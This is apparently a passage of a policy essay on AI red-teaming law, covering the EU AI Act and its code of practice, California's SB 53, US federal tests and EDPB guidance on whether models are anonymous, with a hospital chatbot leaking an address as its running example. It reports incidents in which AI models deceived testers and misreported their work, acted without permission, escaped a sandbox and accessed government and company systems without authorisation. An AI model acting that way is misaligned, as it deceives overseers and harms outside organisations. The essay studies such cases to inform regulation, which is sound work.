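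On 30 October 2023, the G7, a group of large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code recommends "independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming. On the same day, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that contained the definition of red-teaming now in NIST's glossary. The order also introduced a legal reporting duty for "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could pose serious risks to security. The duty initially applied to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

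To enforce the duty, the administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) says companies were to send the Commerce Department information that included their safety tests. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before they were released to the public, and that companies had to "meet that bar". Companies had committed to categories of tests, but NIST still had to develop a uniform way of assessing safety, so two companies could have reported honestly and still sent the government results that it couldn't compare.

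The order required developers to report how their models had performed in red-teaming. This was narrower than a requirement to red-team the models, which is how Eichen describes it in an IAPP article written while the order was in force. A company that had done little testing could have had little to report.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule but never finished it, so the order is weak evidence for or against compulsory reporting. Officials remained interested in unreleased models after the order ended. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

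### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI researchers had found two main problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

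This is good evidence that tests before release can stop a launch. OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead, since it had a release date and was about to hold its annual developer conference, but it didn't. That counts against the view that developers test only for show.

It is much weaker evidence for a legal duty. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard for passing and decided that the model had failed. Another company could get the same results and release its model. Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had accessed government websites without authorisation. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about cancelled launches than about launches that went ahead despite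 worrying results.

The case also illustrates the missing threshold. The reported complaint about deception was that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra likewise compares it with the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A developer can use such comparisons to see whether its models are improving, but not whether they are good enough to release. The problems reported in GPT-6.1 Astra also don't concern personal data in the parameters, and a model that was honest and asked permission at every step could still contain the man's address.

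### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication of access to patients' personal details. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident in September.

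The agent did this in a test run, so a rule that applies only at release might have come too late. There was another such case that summer. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI has since put more weight on earlier checks. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research,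 internal use and public release. If regulators follow the same logic, they will ask for evidence at several points before release as well as at release itself.

Red-teaming the agent might not have prevented the breach. An agent can behave well in thousands of trials and then encounter a weakly protected website that no tester thought to include. The statistics were on a government server, so the agent did not reveal training data. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes gaps in Australia's own cyber defences. A conventional security team testing the portal might have found the weakness without AI.

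The government's response was mostly about what happens after an incident. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it does not yet commit the government to requiring such reporting. The review also raised a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

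This emphasis makes sense because the government learned in September of a breach that had happened in June, and a red-team report from before the breach would not have told it any sooner. A reporting deadline might have, though it would help only if officials acted on what they received. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

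### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism of red-teaming is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The paper surveyed research papers and exercises by AI companies, and found little agreement on what red-teaming was for, what testers should attack, who should do it or what should happen to the results. It concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues still wanted companies to red-team, and proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer about each exercise.

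Anthropic's detailed 2026 system card and FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' safeguards both improve on the practice that Feffer and colleagues surveyed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal safety tests, at least, can have expensive consequences. But the criticism still applies to anyone who offers a clean result as proof of general safety. As late as September 2026, Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of existing testing.

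If a law requires only that developers conduct adversarial testing, a company can comply by having two employees do it for an afternoon. The law may even reward such token exercises, because a company that searches harder finds more failures and has more to explain to the regulator. CSET's warning about loosely worded requirements applies to such a law.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by making companies disclose who did the testing, for how long, with what access and against which harms. They can also protect companies from punishment merely for finding a fault and fixing it. In the IAPP article, Eichen recommends accreditation for testing, like that for other kinds of audit. Very detailed rules can become outdated quickly as attackers' methods change, and companies will prepare for whatever test the law describes. It is probably better to put the purpose and the disclosure requirements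 in the law and leave the methods to guidance that officials can revise. The US order took roughly this approach by having NIST write guidelines.

A $30,000 red team is a trivial expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a company with five employees. Legislators can exempt small developers, as the US order in effect did with its computing threshold. Such exemptions work less well for privacy than for some other risks, because even a tiny company can run a chatbot on thousands of medical records.

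The public exercises that Kennedy and colleagues propose would help, but an occasional event can't cover every update. A more general solution is for the developer to test the model once on behalf of all its customers, and for the hospital to test what it has added, such as the document store and the permissions. This works only if the developer shares enough of its results for customers to see which risks it tested and which it left to them.

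Testing could expose trade secrets such as parameters and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a detailed report of a successful attack could help the next attacker. These risks are stronger reasons to limit what is published than to avoid testing. Testers can work on the developer's own machines under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer can give the full results to the regulator and a summary to the public. Drug companies already submit confidential information to regulators in this way.

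If the training data contains personal data, giving testers access to it exposes strangers' records to more people. That favours small teams and tools that search the data without displaying it. Secrecy also limits public scrutiny. Outsiders have the Australian review's recommendations but not its findings, so they can't judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

If a law requires only testing, a developer can comply by finding a leak, recording it and releasing the product anyway. Some laws go further and let testing count in a company's favour. According to Eichen, Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, allowed companies to comply by demonstrating "adversarial testing or red teaming". A government under pressure to act may also require tests because doing so lets it postpone the harder decision about which results are unacceptable.

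Supporters of testing reply that regulators need test results before they can set sensible limits, and that a duty to test can exist alongside other rules. This argument is more convincing for privacy than for many other AI risks, because privacy law already has substantive rules. The hospital needs a legal basis for using its patients' letters, however well the assistant performs in tests. The greater danger is that an overworked authority will accept a long red-team report and never ask whether the hospital needed to connect the letters to the assistant at all.

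## What AI laws and official frameworks require

Few AI laws require companies to red-team their systems. The EU comes closest by requiring developers of the most powerful models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Other EU rules require systems to withstand attacks, which developers would struggle to show without attempting some. California requires developers to disclose how they assessed their models but lets them choose the method, while the US federal government and the UK rely on voluntary tests and guidance. A company could satisfy most of these rules without testing whether its model reveals someone's address, because the risks they name are usually weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

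### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for models and for systems. Article 55 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*) applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

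The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model to the group, as the law firm CMS explains in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*.

The provider of such a model, usually its developer, must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. Article 55 sets no date for the tests, but Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluations "in particular" before the model first goes on the market. The recital allows internal or independent external testing.

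The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of what developers must document. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to describe its training data, including where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, but nothing in the list refers to personal data. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must add its evaluation methods and results and, "where applicable", a detailed description of its adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Because adversarial testing is compulsory for these models, a developer would struggle to use "where applicable" to justify omitting the description. The developer keeps this file and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

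Because the duty concerns the model, it normally falls on the hospital's supplier, not the hospital. CMS reads the Act more broadly, arguing that a company offering its own chatbot on a model above the threshold would technically have to comply too. That is hard to reconcile with the EU's own code on the subject, which covers providers of models, not of systems. If the hospital had licensed a model trained with less computing power, the supplier would have no duty under Article 55 to test it adversarially, even though a smaller model can contain an address too.

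### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The part on systemic risk is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, while other developers must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

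A signatory to the code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It must test the model for each systemic risk it identifies, using suitable methods, and some of the testing must be open-ended to reveal behaviour nobody predicted. Red-teaming is only one of the code's example methods, alongside benchmarks and simulations.

The code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are guarding against, and to use techniques that make it harder for the model to underperform on purpose. They must also try to defeat the safeguards, for example by jailbreaking the model or training it further. Depending on the risk, their access may include the model's raw probabilities, its internal activations, relevant training data and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes 20 business days as an appropriate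 minimum for most evaluations.

A signatory must also involve independent outside testers unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searched early and properly and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code requires more than testing. A signatory may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or withhold or restrict the model. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must always include a safety margin and, for the main risks, be measurable. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard that OpenAI had set for itself. Companies also set their own standards under the code, but they must justify them to the AI Office.

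The company's Model Report contains all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of the access and resources the testers had, and any available reports from outside testers, subject to confidentiality. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more. Five samples are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they let officials see what the company counted as a pass.

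The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials could therefore receive the full results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The code does not require officials to approve a release. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

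### Whether a privacy leak can be a systemic risk

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Privacy is not one of the four, but an appendix includes "privacy and the protection of personal data" among a dozen examples that signatories must draw on when they list other possible systemic risks. Signatories must therefore consider privacy, but they have to test for privacy harms only if they conclude that their model poses a systemic risk of them.

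There is a reasonable case for sometimes treating a privacy risk as systemic under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. The code of practice lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including dependence on the model's reach and harm that is difficult to reverse. The privacy risk from a model that has memorized thousands of people's medical details, and that hundreds of companies have built into their products, has both features.

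A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much less capable models can also reproduce personal data from their training. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to make clear that the duties concern only risks specific to the most advanced models. On that view, most leaks of training data would fall outside Article 55, and a leak of one man's address almost certainly would. The code fits models that infer facts about people from innocent text better, since that ability may well improve as models become more capable.

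A developer that classified privacy as a systemic risk would have to test for it unusually well. Its testers could have enough access to look for the address directly in the model. But under the code, the developer decides whether privacy counts as a systemic risk. The Model Report must describe how the developer identified its risks, so the AI Office can at least ask why privacy was left out.

The code also applies to privacy after an incident. If a signatory's model contributes to a serious incident that infringes EU laws protecting fundamental rights, the signatory must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. A large leak of personal data could qualify. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters, the limit is five days.

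### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it regards informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

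The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses it access to a model or supplies misleading information. Without that rule, a developer might withhold its test results and accept a modest penalty to avoid a larger one for what the tests had found.

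The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

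Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a model causes harm while a company is still testing it, the company could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply. The code goes further and has signatories assess risks during development, but signing is voluntary.

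The AI Office may also have too few people to scrutinise what it receives. The drafting experts recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 for work on the AI Act as a whole. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

### Rules that imply adversarial testing

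The AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as those used for certain decisions about jobs, credit or public services. For these systems, the duty applies to the whole system, and the rules do not mention red-teaming.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must also test each system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. This sets a pass mark that the company cannot adjust after seeing the results, which red-teaming usually lacks. A strict threshold can require many tests. If a provider decided that no more than one answer in 10,000 may expose personal data, it would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the system meets that limit, according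 to the rule of three.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail and against "confidentiality attacks". A provider can hardly know whether these measures work without attacking the system, so the article implies adversarial testing without prescribing it.

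Both articles cover privacy only indirectly. It is one of the fundamental rights covered by Article 9, and the "confidentiality attacks" in Article 15 could naturally include the extraction of training data, but Article 15 does not define the term. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. Until standards or courts settle what counts as a confidentiality attack, one provider might test for memorized records while another protects only its document store, and both could believe they had complied.

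The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law passed in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law's stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, and the lower figure is the maximum for smaller companies.

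The hospital's assistant would probably not count as high-risk while it only answered questions about appointments and aftercare, but it would if the hospital started using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

The same amending law added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result. According to the law's preamble, adequate safeguards must demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider of an image generator would find this very difficult to demonstrate without adversarial testing, whatever the size of its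 model. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban protects people's private lives from fabricated images, but not from the release of real records.

### California's duty to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. Lawmakers don't yet know which rules would work, and a disclosure law produces evidence they can use to write better ones.

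The act applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The act doesn't prescribe a testing method, so a company could comply without red-teaming if it truthfully described what it had done.

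The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size, but it applies to a company that fails to follow its own published framework. A developer that promises a month of outside red-teaming and delivers a week therefore breaks the law, while one that promised nothing might not. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, and Ziosi and colleagues treat their level of detail as one of the choices that will decide how well the law works.

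California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition does not include privacy harms, so a chatbot that gave out the medical history of every patient in California would not meet it.

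SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### Voluntary federal tests in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed it by early August. The tests, ideally run before a model's general release, measure whether it can carry out cyberattacks. The government invites companies to take part and cannot penalise them under the framework for declining. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about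 the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests are.

Some observers doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The order rules out any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that the result is a licensing system in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

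The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks will think carefully before declining a test. But although the American arrangement gives the government much of a licensing authority's power, it lacks the published criteria for passing, the right to challenge a decision and the uniform rules that a licensing system normally has.

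The distinction hardly matters for privacy, because the tests Stanciuc describes concern hacking. A model that is good at hacking could help someone steal a hospital's records, but measuring that ability would not show whether the model had memorized any such records.

Members of Congress have made three proposals that would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some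 of the harm their models cause to third parties. None would override stronger state laws.

### Where the rules name privacy

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, is a companion to the agency's general framework for managing AI risks. Data privacy is one of the 12 risks it covers. The profile suggests that red-teamers check whether a model outputs samples of its training data, reveals personal or confidential information, or is vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that determines whether a given record was in the training data. These checks are close to what a test for the man's address would need. But the profile is voluntary, and companies don't have to tell anyone whether they followed it.

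The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is also voluntary. It calls on developers to have models and systems security-tested before release, preferably by independent testers, and to share the findings with the organisations that will run them. It also recommends that developers check whether users could reconstruct non-public training data from a model's outputs. The European standards body ETSI based its standard EN 304 223 on the UK code. A hospital could make either document binding by writing it into its supplier contract. This would give the hospital a right to see test results, which it does not have under the AI Act.

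Since August 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out what assessors look for, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including violations of privacy and of people's rights over their personal information. Providers must compile at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and the chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 questions.

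A pass mark like this is rare, but it offers little protection for personal data. The document requires only 20 questions on some risks, including personal information. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained only 20 on personal information, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model could fail all ten and still pass easily with 99%. A prepared list of questions is also closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming.

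The table compares the main rules, from the most to the least binding within each region.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What is tested, and when | Who receives the results | Maximum penalty | Does it name privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and code (named duty) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model, mainly before release | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Only in the code, as an example of a risk to consider |
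| EU: Articles 9 and 15 (implied duty) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The system, before release | Authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, but they cover fundamental rights and "confidentiality attacks" |
| California: SB 53 (duty to disclose) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | The model, by a method the company chooses; summary due at release | The public, and the state for internal use | $1 million per violation | No |
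| US: federal tests (voluntary) | Developers that accept the invitation | The model's hacking ability, before general release | The government | None in the framework | No, the tests concern hacking |
| US: NIST profile (voluntary) | Any organisation that adopts it | Model and system, throughout their life | Nobody outside the organisation | None | Yes, and it suggests red-teaming for leaks |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Developers and operators that adopt them | Model and system, before release | Organisations that run the system | None | Yes, through checks on exposure of training data |
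| China: generative AI rules (assessment before registration) | Providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion | The service's answers, before launch | The authorities | Refusal of registration | Yes, among 31 risks |

Voluntary documents describe privacy testing most precisely. This is partly because the binding laws on frontier AI deal with disasters that no earlier law covered, while lawmakers could assume that privacy law would cover personal data.

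### Red-team records as evidence

Thorough red-teaming leaves a record of the flaws a company knew about in its product. CMS warns that this record could matter under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. A court might be more willing to find an AI tool defective if red-teaming had shown the developer that it produced harmful output. The harm can include medically recognised psychological damage, so someone whose address the tool leaked might have a claim if a stranger used it to terrorise them.

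Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk cannot lawfully skip testing or leave it undocumented to avoid creating evidence against itself. Companies may instead have their lawyers arrange the testing and claim that the reports are confidential legal advice. CMS thinks this might work in Slovenia, for example, if the testing was part of preparing advice on the system's liabilities, but it knows of no case that settles the point. If a company uses outside testers, a claimant can also seek the records from them.

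CMS notes that a model's developer may disclaim liability once a customer connects its own document store, and that the customer then becomes responsible for red-teaming the combined system. The hospital can test its permissions and filters, but it could be held responsible for personal data in a model it cannot inspect.

These requirements do not replace ordinary privacy law. The AI Act, as reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, expressly leaves the GDPR in force. Even if the hospital's supplier had good reasons to leave privacy off its list of systemic risks, a data protection authority can still ask what the supplier's model contains.

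## What data protection authorities expect developers to test

In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023), Canada's privacy commissioners ask developers for two tests. Developers should use red-teaming to look for unintended inappropriate uses, and then reduce the risk of those uses. Under a different principle, if revealing the training data would affect people's privacy, developers should test how vulnerable the system is to data extraction and other methods that could expose the data to a third party.

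A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose an employer pastes a worker's messages into the hospital's assistant and asks whether she is likely to be pregnant. If the assistant guesses, it has helped with an inappropriate use without leaking training data. The commissioners treat such a guess as collecting personal information, which needs legal authority. If a patient asks for directions to the clinic and the answer includes the home address of the man who has never been a patient, the assistant has leaked training data even though the request was appropriate.

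The tests also need different evidence. A grader can recognise the pregnancy guess just by reading the conversation. Confirming that the address came from the training data requires searching that data, which the hospital doesn't have. The remedies also differ. The commissioners accept terms of use as one way to reduce misuse, but they cannot remove an address from a model.

The commissioners refer to the vulnerability of the "system", so a developer could argue that it only needs to test the finished product. They also don't make clear how binding their advice is. They say much of it will be necessary to comply with privacy law, but the principles do not bind any particular investigation. A developer that never tested for extraction would not automatically be breaking the law, but it would have trouble demonstrating compliance, which the commissioners also expect developers to do.

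### When a model counts as anonymous

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. In its opinion of December 2024, the EDPB answered no and said that authorities must decide case by case.

Whether a model is anonymous matters because the GDPR covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, nobody has a right under the GDPR to ask what it contains about them. The EDPB also considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of operating the model. Developers therefore have a strong motive to claim that their models are anonymous, which gives authorities good reason to check.

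Some models cannot qualify. If a company trains a model on recordings of a woman's voice in order to imitate her, the model contains her personal data by design. For models with no such purpose, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface;
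- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning for each person whose data the developer used, so a low average is not enough. If the training data mentions 10 million people and the model reveals one man's address whenever someone asks for it, the model is not anonymous. A random sample of 10,000 people would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including him, so testers have to look for the people whose data the model is most likely to have memorized.

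The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". The hospital's 3,000 failed attempts could at best show that such attempts succeed less than about 0.1% of the time, and a developer with a similar result could not tell from the opinion whether that is low enough.

The EDPB notes in its opinion that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically. This helps with one problem in grading test results, since a wrong house number does not by itself show that an answer contains no personal data.

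### Which attackers count

The EDPB assesses both likelihoods using the GDPR's standard of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. An authority should consider the training data and training method, the setting in which the developer releases the model, and the technology available now and in development. It should also consider what other information an attacker might have, and what it would cost to obtain.

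For example, a model might produce a street name and a rare illness but no personal name. A neighbour might recognise the patient from these details even if a stranger could not. Technology matters because an attack that only a research laboratory can afford today may be cheap in two years. This is a particular problem for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

Developers must also consider people who gain access without permission, such as a thief who copies the parameters. The EDPB accepts that an authority might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use, and might expect different levels of testing for each. Restricting access can therefore help a developer's case, but the developer still has to show that the restrictions work.

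Paragraph 44 of the opinion is the most important for red-teaming. In it, the EDPB acknowledges that developers can reduce the likelihood of a leak during development and after release, but adds that an evaluation of anonymity "should also consider direct access to the model". Later the EDPB explains that measures affecting a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction. Training a model to refuse requests for addresses may be an example.

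The hospital's two-week test therefore provides very little evidence that the supplier's model is anonymous. Another customer might use the same model without the hospital's filters.

### What a passed test proves

In paragraph 55, the EDPB lists attacks that a developer's tests could cover. These include regurgitation, in which training data appears in the model's output, membership inference, and attribute inference, which reveals a further fact about a person in the training data. The list also includes exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction, which all aim to recover information about the data behind the model. Authorities should look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests, so trying each attack once would count for little.

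The EDPB adds that passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Developers can still show that a model is anonymous, even though someone can always invent another attack, because the EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model to be insignificant, not zero, and accepts other evidence besides testing. Authorities should also examine how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether it used effective privacy techniques in training, such as differential privacy. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a trained model reveals. The limit holds even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so it can support a claim of anonymity beyond the attacks a developer has tested.

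### The duty to test and keep records

Under the GDPR, the duty to test comes from several general rules. Article 5 requires organisations to demonstrate compliance, and Article 25 requires them to design data protection into what they do. Article 32, on security, calls for regular testing of protective measures where appropriate. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and planned safeguards, if processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. According to the EDPB, the GDPR's documentation duties apply to training a model even if the developer intends the result to be anonymous.

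The EDPB wants authorities to check a developer's file, which should ideally report who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, along with the results. The file should also contain the threat model behind the developer's safeguards and any advice from its data protection officer. For each source of training data, it should describe the steps the developer took to make people harder to identify.

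These records matter because the developer has a duty to demonstrate compliance. If an authority reads the file and isn't convinced that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can conclude that the developer has breached that duty, even if it hasn't extracted the man's address. A developer that skipped testing because it feared the results would be in a weak position.

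If the model contains personal data, the hospital has its own, smaller duty to assess whether the supplier developed it lawfully, for example by asking where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The riskier the hospital's use of the model, the more thorough this assessment should be.

### From principles to a procedure

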